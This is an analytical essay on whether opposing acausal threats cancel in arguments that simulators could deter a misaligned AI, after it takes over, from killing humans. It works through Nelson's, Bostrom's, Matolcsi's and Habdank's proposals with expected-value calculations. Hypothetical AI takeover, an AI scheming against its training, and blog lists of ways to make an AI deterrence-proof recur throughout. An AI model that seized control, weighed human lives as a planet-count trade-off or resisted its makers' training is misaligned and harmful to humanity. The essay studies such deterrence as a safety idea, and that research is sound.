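# Do opposing acausal threats cancel? Threats, rewards and Pascal's mugging in the case for an AI sparing humans

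## How a party with no causal contact could give an AI a reason to spare humans

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers wanted. The usual example is an AI that only wants paperclips. It bears humans no ill will, but if it ever gained the power to kill them all, it might do so to turn their planet into paperclips. Since at least 2007, several writers have argued that even this AI could have a reason to spare humans. Some party that it cannot observe, in another possible world or outside what it takes to be the universe, might punish it for killing them or reward it for sparing them. Critics reply that anyone can imagine countless such parties with opposite demands, so an AI could disregard them all.

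A party has acausal influence on an AI when it affects the AI's choice only because the AI reasons about what that party would do, with no signal passing between them. A demander is any party, real or hypothetical, that makes a punishment or reward depend on how the AI treats humans. A demander can have acausal influence either because the AI is unsure of its own location or because the demander can predict what the AI will do.

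### Simulation and prediction

A simulator is a demander that runs the world the AI takes to be real and can respond to what the AI does there. Base reality is a world that nobody simulates. An AI in base reality has no simulator that could punish or reward it, but if simulations can be realistic enough, it cannot know this, so it has to consider what a simulator would do to it.

Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* retells a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong in which an AI locked in a box threatens its human guard. The AI says that it is running a million conscious copies of him, that every copy is hearing the same speech, and that it will torture the copies unless he lets it out. Even if the guard doesn't care about copies, he cares whether he is one, and with a million copies and one original, the odds are a million to one that he is. If the guard is instead a misaligned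 AI, and the boxed AI is instead a civilization that cares about humans, the same reasoning gives the misaligned AI a reason to spare humans.

Prediction can also give one party a reason to act as another wants, even when it has no doubt about where it is. Alexander's example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. The players sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, but each has a computer that simulates the other's brain perfectly. Each can think of a deal, check by simulation whether the other will accept it and keep to it, and cooperate if so. Alexander and others call this acausal trade. Neither player needs to trust the other, because each can predict what the other will do.

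### Three decision theories

Whether an AI would act on such reasoning depends in part on its decision theory, the rule by which it ranks its options. Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Under evidential decision theory, it picks the act that would lead it to expect the best outcome if it learned it had taken that act. Under logical decision theory, which is a family of theories, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

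Suppose the other player in the prisoner's dilemma is your exact copy. A causal reasoner defects, because nothing it does can change what the copy does. An evidential reasoner cooperates, because its own cooperation is strong evidence that the copy cooperates too. A logical reasoner also cooperates, because the same procedure produces both choices.

Evidential and logical reasoners give different answers to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In Alexander's version, God flips a coin. On tails he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have handed over $5 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and he asks for the $5. Causal and evidential reasoners both refuse, because paying now would neither cause nor indicate anything except a loss of $5. A logical reasoner who judges whole policies as they looked before the toss will pay, because a policy of paying had an expected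 value of $499,997.50 at that point.

The possibility of being in a simulation gives even an AI that follows causal decision theory a reason to spare humans. If a simulator exists, its reward is an ordinary effect of what the AI does, so the AI only has to discount that reward by the chance that the simulator exists. An AI that is certain it lives in base reality is harder to persuade. Sparing humans only sets back its goals in its own world, so causal decision theory gives it no reason to do so. Evidential or logical decision theory may give it one, provided that it values paperclips in other worlds.

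### Nelson's deterrent

In 2007, Rolf Nelson posted a detailed version of the idea to SL4, a mailing list on superhuman AI. He asked readers to imagine two possible futures for 2040. In one, people build a strong AI that is friendly to humans. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and which is about to convert the Earth into computing hardware to do it. Nelson stipulated that nothing anyone does beforehand can change the odds of either future, and asked what people could still do to deter the rogue AI.

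Nelson publicly promised that if the friendly future comes about, he will ask the friendly AI, around 2050, to copy the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same beliefs, goals and observations, and to run the copy until it thinks it is about to decide humanity's fate. If the copy tries to destroy mankind, he will shut it down before it finishes its calculation. If it relents, rewrites itself to be friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate, he will let it finish. A rogue AI in the other future, having read the whole internet, knows of the promise and cannot tell whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050.

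People often remember Nelson's promise as a threat. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), a text addressed to AI systems, mentions only the switching-off when it summarizes the promise. But Nelson promised both a punishment and a reward, and used both words. So did a blog on the "AI Deterrence Problem", evidently his own, whose entries run from October 2007 to the December post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). It describes a powerful friend who controls the simulation, rewards the AI if it is nice and punishes it if it is mean. In the 2007 promise, though, the punishment is being switched off and the copy's whole reward is being left on. Whether leaving it on is a gift or just the withdrawal of a threat depends on what the copy would have had if Nelson had never tried to influence it. This matters a good deal to anyone who thinks an AI should refuse to give in to threats.

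A technical draft on the blog shows that the scheme can work even if the AI only slightly suspects that someone else controls its reward. Alice and Bob flip a coin for the right to build an AI. Alice would succeed in building a friendly one. Bob would mistakenly build a version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximizes reward. Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will build Bob's machine anyway and feed it exactly what it would have observed had Bob won, so the machine can't tell from its inputs who won. Seizing the world without regard to humans is worth 1 to the machine if Bob won and 0 if Alice won, because her AI would then cut off its reward. Seizing the world while leaving people their autonomy is worth 0.999 in both cases. If the machine gives probability *p* to Alice having won, ruthlessness is worth 1 − *p* on average, and restraint is better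 when *p* exceeds 0.001. The argument depends mostly on the assumption behind the 0.999, that a powerful AI loses almost no reward by sparing humans.

The draft's punishment works because the machine values only reward, which a simulator controls. The 400-decimal calculation in Nelson's first version also suits a simulation, because a calculation completed inside one is still complete. A paperclipper is harder to influence. It may not count simulated paperclips as paperclips, in which case permission to carry on inside the simulation is worth nothing to it.

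Nelson did not think he had found the best wording, or that he needed to. He added a second-order promise to ask a friendly AI, once one exists, which promise made in 2007 would have worked best, and then to act as though he had made that one. *Adam Elga on deterrence* takes its title from a precedent in philosophy, a 2004 paper by Adam Elga. In Elga's story, the villain Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a perfect duplicate of him, in surroundings just like his own, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender because he cannot tell which of the two he is, but admitted to some discomfort with this conclusion. The blogger suspected that Elga would not have surrendered.

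The blog also lists things that could make an AI deterrence-proof. The AI might destroy the world before it considers simulations, or faulty logic might lead it to rule them out. It might hold as an axiom that its world is real, either because its programmers wrote that in or because the axiom evolved as a useful one. It might make many simulated copies of itself. Its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation, or include a rule against letting anyone manipulate it by reward or punishment. Turchin adds doubts about credibility, since the rogue AI may not believe that anyone will build a friendly AI, that the friendly AI could model it, or that Nelson would have access to it. Neither list includes a rival simulator with the opposite demand.

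### From anthropic capture to a payment in planets

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea a more general form and a name, anthropic capture. The name comes from anthropic reasoning, or reasoning about which of many possible observers one is, and has nothing to do with the company Anthropic. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, cites Bostrom's book and defines anthropic capture as a way of controlling an AI in which the AI thinks it may be in a simulation and so tries to act in ways its simulators would reward. EA Forum's *Capability control method* lists it under incentive methods, alongside measures such as keeping an AI in a box. On this definition, the AI's belief that it may have simulators and its guess at what they want are enough to give it a reason to act, even if nobody has made a promise.

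David Matolcsi's 2024 proposal specifies who runs the simulations and on what terms. It starts with a world where people build a superintelligence that shares their aims and go on to settle a large part of the universe. They then use a small fraction of their resources to simulate many societies that are on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over its world and has not yet had time to build far cleverer successors. Matolcsi thinks computer simulations will be enough, but if they aren't, he is willing to set aside physical planets and watch life evolve on them.

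In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI takes over and the simulators watch what it does next. To win their approval, it must stabilize the world, prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave humans unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that neither it nor any later version of it will ever harm them. It must also let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only to stop them from wiping themselves out.

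If the AI does all this, the simulators check that the commitment is sound, reveal themselves and give the AI 10 planets in the outer world, which it may use for anything except torturing sentient beings. If it harms humans, or tests whether it is in a simulation before making the commitment, they stop it. For ethical reasons they might not shut it down, but the best it can then expect is a server to run on.

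Under Matolcsi's terms, the AI makes a binding commitment to spare humans before it can tell whether it is in a simulation. As it spreads across the galaxy, it will grow more confident that it is in base reality, since few simulators would build so large a world. If it had only decided to spare humans, without binding itself, it could then change its mind.

An AI that has taken over a real world knows, if only from reading proposals like this one, that successful civilizations may run such simulations, and that if they do, simulated young AIs will outnumber real ones. If it wants paperclips, it loses one planet by sparing humans if it is in base reality, and gains 10 if it is in one of these simulations. On those figures, and if twice the planets are worth twice as much to it, sparing humans is the better choice whenever it puts the chance of being in such a simulation above one in eleven.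 This also holds for an AI that doesn't value simulated paperclips, because the reward is planets in the outer world, where the paperclips it makes are real.

Matolcsi would ask more of an AI with limited wants, such as one that cares only about surviving or about finishing some large but finite task. It gets a guarantee of survival, or of finishing its task, only if it hands power to a successor that serves humanity. If it merely leaves humans alone, its chance is 50%, and if it needlessly harms them, at most 25%. If an AI could have schemed but instead let its makers train it into alignment, the simulators would revive it as it was before that training and reward it at least as well as one that took over and then gave the world back. Otherwise, the AI would gain more by taking over.

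Matolcsi regards this as acausal trade in more concrete terms. Humans in the worlds where humanity succeeds give up planets they could have filled with something they value more than paperclips, in exchange for human survival in the worlds where humanity fails. He also rejects threats, partly on moral grounds, and holds that his offer contains none, because most AIs would be glad that the simulated versions of themselves had existed at all.

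### Two forms of the objection

Matolcsi says one way his plan could fail is that there may be too many possible simulators with too many different goals. An AI that took them all seriously might become so unsure what any simulator wants that it would do what it had already intended, or it might obey whichever simulator seemed most likely, whether or not it was friendly to humans. He thinks this is improbable. Turchin states the worry more generally, for Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that even a slim chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God the rational bet. Turchin concedes that most of his own arguments to future AIs are of that type, and he distinguishes two objections.

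One objection is that opposite demands cancel. For every simulator that rewards an AI for sparing humans, one can describe another that rewards it for killing them, and small considerations on either side may offset each other. Philosophers call the same reply to Pascal the many-gods objection, since a rival god might reward unbelief. Turchin's example is rather weak, because his opposing consideration is that humans might one day rebel, which is a practical reason to kill them and doesn't involve anyone demanding it. A better example would be a civilization, opposed to Matolcsi's, that simulates young AIs to find and reward the most ruthless ones.

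The other objection is that an AI should ignore such speculative demands whether or not they balance. The standard comparison is with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger could get you to hand over your wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it dominates your expected-value calculation. Turchin presents ignoring all such deals as a protection against blackmail. That wording mixes two motives for refusing an offer, that it is too improbable to bother with and that giving in to threats encourages people to make them.

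A person can accept either objection and reject the other. If only one demander were conceivable and it wanted humans alive, no opposing demand would cancel its own, but an AI could still dismiss that demander as far-fetched. If an AI thought it was probably in a simulation, it could hardly dismiss its simulators as improbable, but it might find their likely wishes so evenly divided that they gave it no reason to choose one action over another.

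## Working out what it would take for opposing demands to cancel

An AI that treats these demands as a gamble has to estimate three quantities. A demander's weight is how much it counts in the AI's calculation. If the AI thinks it may be in a simulation, the weight is the probability that this demander is running the simulation. If the AI cares about many possible worlds, the weight is the demander's share of those worlds. The stake is how much the AI gains or loses, by its own goals, if the demander carries out its promise or threat. The loss from sparing humans is what the AI gives up by leaving them alive where no demander responds, such as the raw material of one planet.

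Multiply each demander's weight by its stake, and add up the results for every demander who wants humans alive. Do the same for every demander who wants them dead. The AI should spare humans when the first total minus the second exceeds the cost of sparing, multiplied by the weight of the worlds where the AI has to bear it. In symbols:

Σ wᵢsᵢ − Σ vⱼtⱼ > bc

Here *w* and *s* are the weights and stakes of the demanders who want humans alive, *v* and *t* are those of the demanders who want them dead, *c* is the cost, and *b* is the weight of the worlds where the AI bears it.

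The number of demanders on each side does not appear in the inequality. The many-gods objection matches every friendly simulator with an imagined hostile one, which shows that the second total is above zero, but not that it is close to the first. A single demander can outweigh a thousand others if its weight times its stake is large enough. A demander with a weight of 0.01 and a stake of 200 planets exactly offsets one with a weight of 0.2 and a stake of 10, which is why vast stakes at tiny probabilities need separate treatment.

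Many imaginable simulators have no preference about whether humans survive. Suppose one of them runs young AIs to find the best design for a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, and gives 10 planets as a reward for a perfect one. If leaving some sunlight for humans makes the design 1% worse, and the reward falls in proportion, then sparing them loses the AI 0.1 planets in that simulation. That loss counts in favor of killing humans, but to offset a simulator that gives 10 planets for human survival, this one would need 100 times as much weight. A simulator whose test the AI can pass equally well either way adds nothing to either side.

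### An example in planets

A rival simulator could counter the offer of 10 planets for sparing humans by offering 10 planets for killing them. The AI has probability *p* of being in the first simulator's simulation and probability *q* of being in the rival's. Otherwise it is in base reality, where sparing humans means giving up 1 planet. A simulator gives nothing to an AI that does the opposite of what the simulator wants. The AI cares only about planets outside the simulation, and values each additional planet equally.

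Sparing humans is then worth 10*p* planets on average. Killing them is worth 10*q*, plus 1 planet if the AI is in base reality, which has a probability of 1 − *p* − *q*. So sparing wins when

10(*p* − *q*) > 1 − *p* − *q*.

Without the rival, *q* is zero and sparing wins when *p* is above 1/11, as with the original offer.

Now let *p* be 0.2 and *q* be 0.1. The left side is 1.0 and the right side is 0.7, so the AI should spare humans even though a rival with half the weight is offering just as much for killing them. If *q* rises to 0.15, the left side falls to 0.5 and the right side to 0.65, and the AI should kill them. The simulators who want humans alive are still a third more likely than their rivals, but that lead is too small to outweigh the value of the planet to the AI.

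With *p* at 0.2, the break-even value of *q* is about 0.133, so an opponent of the ten-planet offer only has to show that the rival is more than two thirds as likely as the friendly simulator. But a favorable ratio of *p* to *q* isn't enough for a defender. If *p* is 0.02 and *q* is 0.01, the friendly simulator is again twice as likely as its rival, but the left side is only 0.1 and the right side is 0.97. The AI should kill, because it is now almost certainly in base reality and the difference between two small probabilities is small.

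Two assumptions in the example affect these results. The first is that every simulator rewards one outcome or the other. If the AI also gives a probability of 0.3 to simulations whose owners don't respond to how it treats humans, then with *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.15, the probability of base reality drops from 0.65 to 0.35. The AI puts no value on a simulated planet, so its expected loss from sparing humans also drops to 0.35. That is less than the expected gain of 0.5, so the AI now does better by sparing them. Indifferent simulators can make sparing humans the better choice because they make it less likely that the planet the AI gives up is real.

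The other assumption is that the AI values only planets outside the simulation. If it values simulated paperclips as much as real ones, it gives up a planet wherever it spares humans, and the right side is always 1. With *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.1, it would then be indifferent.

### How the cost sets the standard of balance

Suppose now that sparing humans means giving up only 0.01 planet, perhaps because they can live on a small part of the Earth while the AI uses the rest, and that the payments stay at 10 planets. With *p* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.15, the calculation favored killing before, but it now favors sparing. The left side is still 0.5, while the right side is 0.01 × 0.65, or 0.0065.

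| *p* | *q* | Incentive to spare, 10(*p* − *q*) | Expected cost if sparing costs 1 planet | Choice | Expected cost if sparing costs 0.01 planet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | Spare | 0.008 | Spare |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Spare | 0.007 | Spare |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.65 | Kill | 0.0065 | Spare |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.97 | Kill | 0.0097 | Spare |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | Kill | 0.006 | Kill |

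The less the AI gives up by sparing humans, the more exactly the opposing demands must balance before it can disregard them. If sparing them means giving up 1 planet and *p* is 0.2, the rival's offer tips the AI towards killing once *q* passes 0.133. If it means giving up 0.01 planet, *q* has to pass 0.1994, which is within a third of a percent of *p*.

The same thing happens in the Alice and Bob game if we add a third player, Carol, who will also build the machine if she wins but will cut off its reward if it shows restraint. Without Carol, ruthlessness was worth 1 to the machine unless Alice had won, and restraint was worth 0.999 whoever had won. If the machine gives Alice a probability of 0.1, ruthlessness is worth 0.9 on average. With Carol in the game, restraint is worth 0.999 multiplied by the chance that she has not won. Ruthlessness is then the better choice only if Carol's probability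 is above about 0.099, which is almost the same as Alice's because restraint gives up only 0.001 of the reward.

A large loss from sparing humans has the opposite effect. If killing everyone would let the AI start expanding into space sooner, and the head start were worth 100 planets, then the friendly simulators would need a probability above 10/11 even without any opposition. A critic who expects the AI to lose this much therefore hardly needs rival demanders, while one who accepts that the loss is small needs them to be almost perfectly matched.

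### Three claims that go under the name of cancelling

People who say that opposing demands cancel may mean that the demands sum to exactly zero. In the example, this requires *p* and *q* to be equal, as in the last row of the table. The demands then no longer affect the AI's choice, so it should kill humans if sparing them has any cost, and has no reason to prefer either option if sparing is free. Any difference between the weights or the stakes makes the claim of exact cancellation false. But showing that it is false doesn't show that the AI should spare humans, because the difference may favor killing, or may favor sparing by less than the cost.

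A weaker claim is that the demands sum to less than the AI would give up by sparing humans. They may well favor sparing humans, but not by enough to change what the AI does. A critic needs only this claim to conclude that the AI should kill them. It can be true even when the demands are clearly unequal, as when *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.15. But anyone who makes the claim has to say something about how much the AI would give up, because an argument that works if the AI gives up 1 planet may fail if it gives up only 0.01.

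The page *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* gives an argument of this kind. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI. Most of the page discusses a different plan, to train an AI in nested simulations so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. The page argues that the AI could tell when it had, because reality is far larger than any such simulation and contains an explanation of how the AI came to exist.

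According to a footnote, an AI might see a tiny risk that a more powerful simulator, or another AI elsewhere in space, wants it to be nice to humans. It would have to weigh that risk against the resources humans control on its home planet, which would be especially useful early in its expansion. It would also have to consider equally remote possibilities, such as an alien who would be upset if it *didn't* kill the humans.

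The alien adds little to this argument. If *p* is 0.001 and sparing costs 1 planet, the incentive to spare is 0.01 and the expected cost is 0.999, so the AI should kill humans even without the alien. Giving the alien a probability *q* of 0.001 reduces the incentive to zero but doesn't change the choice. The alien can make a difference only where the AI would otherwise have spared humans. If *p* is 0.01 and sparing costs 0.01 planet, the AI should spare humans unless *q* is above about 0.009. *If Anyone Builds It* would then have to give a reason to think the alien is about nine tenths as likely as the friendly demander, and the claim that both are remote isn't such a reason.

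The footnote also says there is no particular reason why the imagined simulators would favor AIs that treat humans well. Taken alone, that is closer to a third claim, that nobody knows which way the demands sum. This is easy to confuse with the claim that they sum to zero, but someone who doesn't know how much money is in two closed boxes can't conclude that the boxes hold the same amount.

The effect of this ignorance depends on how the AI handles it. Suppose the AI can put odds on the possibilities, and thinks it equally likely that *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.1, or the other way round. Its average values for *p* and *q* are then both 0.15, the expected sum is exactly zero, and it should kill. But if it leans 60 to 40 towards the first possibility, which is friendlier to humans, the averages are 0.16 and 0.14, and the incentive to spare humans is 0.2 planet. That is too little if sparing them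 means giving up 1 planet, but ample if it means giving up 0.01, in which case a lean of 50.4 to 49.6 would be enough. An AI can therefore be very unsure whether the demands favour sparing humans on balance and still have sufficient reason to spare them.

An AI might also refuse to settle on any odds because it has no evidence for them, and say only that *p* and *q* are each between 0.1 and 0.2. If it had to give up 0.01 planet to spare humans, sparing them would then leave it anywhere from about 1 planet worse off to about 1 planet better off, so the inequality wouldn't determine what it should do. The AI would need a further rule. If its rule is to leave out whatever it can't estimate and decide on the rest, it will kill humans, because the only thing left to consider is the 0.01 planet it would lose by sparing them. If its rule allows any act that isn't worse across the whole range, it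 may either kill or spare them. So ignorance alone doesn't imply that the AI should kill humans as planned.

Obeying whichever simulator seems most likely is a poor rule for such an AI. Suppose one simulator with a probability of 0.2 wants humans alive, four others with a probability of 0.06 each want them dead, and each offers 10 planets. The rule tells the AI to spare humans, but the four others have a combined probability of 0.24, so killing humans has the higher expected reward (2.4 planets rather than 2), even if sparing them takes no resources. The rule could just as easily lead the AI to kill humans when sparing them would be better for it.

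Not knowing can favor caution when all the possible demands call for the same behavior. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes teaching AI systems a constructed worldview called Simulation Theology. In this worldview, an optimizer outside our universe runs it as a simulation to train humanity. An AI that harms humans makes the simulation less useful, so the optimizer may counteract the AI or end the simulation, and the AI with it.

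To decide whether to carry out a harmful plan, the AI multiplies its credence in the worldview, the chance that the plan would provoke the optimizer into ending the simulation, and the value it places on the simulation continuing. The plan is irrational if the product exceeds the expected gain. Habdank adds that the AI can't tell how much harm the optimizer will tolerate, and concludes that it should do no harm.

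That conclusion assumes that restraint carries no penalty, so an AI that stays well short of the limit is safe wherever the limit lies. Suppose that the AI's credence in the worldview is 0.2, the chance of a response is 0.5, the simulation's continuing is worth 100 to the AI, and the plan would gain it 5. The expected loss is 10, so the plan is irrational. Now suppose the AI also gives a credence of 0.15 to a rival worldview, in which the optimizer has the same chance of ending the simulation if the AI *doesn't* harm humans. The plan still carries an expected loss of 10, but it also avoids one of 7.5. The net expected loss is 2.5, which is less than the gain of 5, so the plan is rational again. If the AI knows neither optimizer's limits, it can no longer be sure of staying safe through restraint.

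Habdank recognizes that a belief in simulators does not make an AI friendly to humans unless it also specifies what the simulation is for. Simulation Theology postulates a purpose, openly chosen to make harming humans against the AI's interests. An AI that fully accepted this worldview would therefore have no rival optimizer to consider. But an AI with a credence of 0.2 in it could assign some of the remaining 0.8 to rival optimizers, and Habdank's inequality has no term for them.

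### Penalties in place of payments

Habdank's optimizer deters the AI with a loss, while the simulators in the planets example offer it a gain. To compare the two, suppose the AI would receive 10 planets in either kind of simulation if the simulator weren't trying to influence it. A simulator who wants humans alive takes the planets away if the AI kills the humans, and a simulator who wants humans dead takes the planets away if the AI spares them. Relative to the baseline of 10 planets, the AI loses 10 if it disobeys and neither gains nor loses if it obeys.

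If *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.1 and the AI gives up 1 planet by sparing humans, sparing them is better by 0.3 planet on average, with either rewards or penalties. With rewards, sparing humans is worth 10 × 0.2, or 2.0 planets, while killing them is worth 10 × 0.1 from the rival simulator plus 0.7 from base reality, or 1.7. With penalties, sparing humans is worth −10 × 0.1, or −1.0, because the rival confiscates the AI's planets, while killing them is worth −10 × 0.2 plus 0.7, or −1.3.

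The same is true for any *p* and *q*. With penalties, sparing is worth −10*q* and killing is worth −10*p* + (1 − *p* − *q*), so sparing again wins when 10(*p* − *q*) exceeds 1 − *p* − *q*. The choice depends only on the difference between obeying and disobeying, which is 10 planets whether the simulator gives them for obedience or takes them away for disobedience. It also makes no difference if one side rewards and the other punishes. If the simulators who want humans alive offer the rewards, sparing is worth 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0, killing is worth 0.7, and the gap is still 0.3.

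An AI can therefore work out this sum without deciding whether Nelson's promise to leave a well-behaved copy running was a reward or the withdrawal of a threat. For the same reason, a critic can offset a promised reward with an imagined punishment if the weights and stakes are large enough.

Whether the simulators use payments or penalties affects how well the AI does overall. If neither simulator had tried to influence it, the AI would have killed the humans and expected to be 0.7 planet above its baseline. Its best choice leaves it 2.0 planets above the baseline with payments and 1.0 below with penalties. An AI facing penalties would prefer that neither simulator had tried to influence it, but if it simply maximizes expected planets, it will still give in to them.

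## Judging whether the opposing demands are equally likely

In a reply to Pascal published in 1746, Denis Diderot wrote that an imam could reason the same way. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* traces the many-gods objection to him. If a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to bet on the Christian God, it is also reason enough to bet on any other god who might offer one. J. L. Mackie, in *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), added that the church with the power to save might be that of the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims or the worshippers of Odin.

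Defenders of Pascal's wager often reply that the possible gods need not be equally probable. A god whom millions have worshipped for centuries may deserve more credence than one a philosopher invented to reward atheists. But Pascal can't easily use this reply, because an infinite reward multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. A god with one chance in a million of existing counts for as much as a god with one chance in two. George Schlesinger therefore proposed that when several bets have infinite expected value, one should take the most probable. Alan Hájek describes this rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* (2022) and reports the complaint that it is ad hoc.

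Planets are a finite reward, so an AI that is promised them needs no special rule to give more weight to a more likely simulator. Unequal probabilities therefore help someone defending the argument about AI more than they helped Pascal.

In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), Derek Leben compares the risk that AI destroys humanity with the risk that humanity dies out because it lacks AI, and treats both as infinite losses. He argues that as long as both are plausible, they cancel, whichever is more likely, and the ordinary benefits of AI decide the matter in its favor. But infinity minus infinity is undefined, so Leben can't conclude that the result is zero. If the losses are enormous but finite, a 2% risk on one side and a 1% risk on the other leave an enormous difference. An AI would make the same mistake if it found one imaginable simulator on each side and concluded that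 the two cancel, without comparing how likely they are.

Hájek also explains in his notes that a rival god damages the wager only if it offers as much as Pascal's God does and makes incompatible demands. Not knowing God's favorite real number doesn't matter if he will save you anyway. Similarly, simulators can disagree about a great deal without giving an AI any reason to kill. Matolcsi would give 10 planets to an AI that left humans physically alive and free, but only 2 to one that killed their bodies and ran their uploaded minds in a virtual world. Another simulator might reverse those rewards. The AI would then be unsure how best to keep humans in existence, but both simulators would still reward it for doing so.

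In 1983, Michael Martin described a god he called the "perverse master", designed to be incompatible with Pascal's. It punishes those who bet on it and rewards those who don't. The equivalent here would be a simulator who looks for AIs that spare humans in the hope of a reward, and punishes them. Such a simulator is easy to describe, but that doesn't settle how much weight to give it.

### AIs do not come from a lottery of all possible minds

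People have also used the many-gods objection against Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical AI that would torture anyone who knew it might one day exist and didn't help to build it. In one online exchange, a critic argued that some other AI might punish people for helping the basilisk. He concluded that it is illogical to obey either AI, since we can't know which will exist.

Another participant replied that people build AIs to do things they find useful, rather than drawing them at random from the space of all possible minds. Even an AI that ended up turning the planet into paperclips would have begun as a machine for making paperclips, which almost no possible mind could do. He guessed that most of the probability lies in less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the whole space. Counting the minds one can imagine on each side is therefore no guide to their probabilities. But he added that even this small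 part of the space contains a vast number of minds, so the basilisk may still be unlikely.

To simulate a young AI that has just taken over a planet, a civilization must have survived long enough to command huge computing resources and must have some reason to use them this way. These requirements may favor simulators who want humans alive or those who want the opposite, but there is no reason to assume in advance that they favor both equally.

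### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks when we may disregard consequences we can't foresee. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. You both then reach every later point on your journeys at a slightly different time, which delays or hurries other people. If one of them conceives a child that day, it will probably be a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. The effects of that child's life depend on your having stopped, and will almost certainly matter more than the help you gave.

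Greaves argues that the good and bad effects almost certainly don't cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract a fixed amount, independently of the rest, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects, so after 10,000 effects it is roughly 100 times the size of one.

You have no more reason to think that stopping will lead to a saint and walking on to a tyrant than to think the reverse. You should therefore give the two possibilities the same probability, so their effects on the expected value of your choice cancel exactly. Greaves calls cases like this simple cluelessness, and thinks they needn't trouble anyone deciding what to do.

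Greaves contrasts them with complex cluelessness, in which we have specific reasons to expect certain indirect effects from an act. Suppose a charity is deciding whether to open a clinic. It may expect healthier patients to earn more and support their families. It may also expect the government to close a clinic of its own in response. The first effect favors opening the clinic and the second counts against it, but unlike the saint and the tyrant, they aren't mirror images of each other. Greaves holds that nobody can settle such a case by treating the two sides as equal.

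*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a reply to Greaves, argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks. If so, a critic of the AI argument can't rely even on the easy cases, where there is no evidence about either of two opposite simulators and it seems natural to let them offset each other.

### What symmetry would have to rest on

An AI is in the simple position only if its evidence would look the same after swapping "spare the humans" and "kill the humans" throughout. Some of its decisions pass this kind of check. If it is choosing whether to build its first factory east or west of a river, a simulator who would reward the eastern site is no more likely than one who would reward the western site.

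Swapping a demand to spare humans for a demand to kill them changes the evidence a great deal. Humans built the AI and left it an enormous record of what they want, which includes staying alive. A few have promised to reward or punish AIs according to how they treat people, and nobody has published a comparable promise to reward an AI for killing everyone. On the other side, if most civilizations lose control of their AIs, then most of those able to run simulations may be AIs that killed their makers. But this is a different kind of evidence, and there is no reason to expect it to have exactly the same weight. An AI guessing what its simulators want is therefore much closer to what Greaves calls complex cluelessness.

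The AI can't avoid the problem by dividing its probability evenly, because the result depends on how it lists the possibilities. In Greaves's example, someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each book has a cover of a single color. If you list the possibilities as "red" and "not red", an even division gives red a probability of one half. If you list the *n* possible colors instead, red gets a probability of 1/*n*, though your evidence is the same.

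Suppose an AI gives a combined probability of 0.3 to simulators who care what happens to humans. If it divides this evenly between those who want humans alive and those who want them dead, each group gets 0.15 and the demands cancel exactly. But it could also list three groups: descendants of humans who want them alive, aliens who want to preserve a rare species, and simulators who want humans dead. Each group then gets 0.1, so *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.1, and sparing humans is the better choice even if it means giving up 1 planet. If the AI had subdivided the hostile simulators instead, it would have reached the opposite result. Greaves considers limiting even division to lists that are natural rather than contrived. That may deal with some examples, but it is hard to say which list of simulators is natural.

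A large number of simulators doesn't guarantee balance either. Suppose that the AI cares about many worlds, and that 10,000 simulators share a weight of 0.3 equally. Each tosses a fair coin to decide whether it wants humans alive or dead. The total weights on the two sides will typically differ by about 0.003. With 10 planets at stake in each simulation, that makes a difference of 0.03 planet, which is more than the 0.007 planet that the AI expects to lose if sparing humans uses 0.01 planet in base reality. With a million simulators, the typical difference falls to 0.003 planet, which is less than the expected loss.

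A larger crowd therefore does bring the opposing demands closer to balance here, because the simulators share a fixed amount of weight, whereas the effects of helping the old lady kept adding up. An AI that didn't know how the coins had fallen would expect no net incentive, whatever the size of the crowd. But this all assumes that coin flips determine what the simulators want. If the 10,000 simulators are civilizations that were each nearly destroyed by an AI, they may well want the same thing, and then having more of them wouldn't balance the demands.

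### Why Earth's heirs stand out

Matolcsi argues that the opposing demands are not equally likely. An AI wondering who might be simulating it would consider who could want to simulate Earth just as humans were building an AI able to take over. The obvious candidates are Earth's own heirs, either the descendants of humans who kept control or AIs that took it from them. Matolcsi thinks the humans' descendants have at least as good a reason to run the simulation as the AIs do, and probably a better one. He infers that the chance of the simulators being friendly is at least as high as the chance that humanity, rather than the AI, ends up with the universe.

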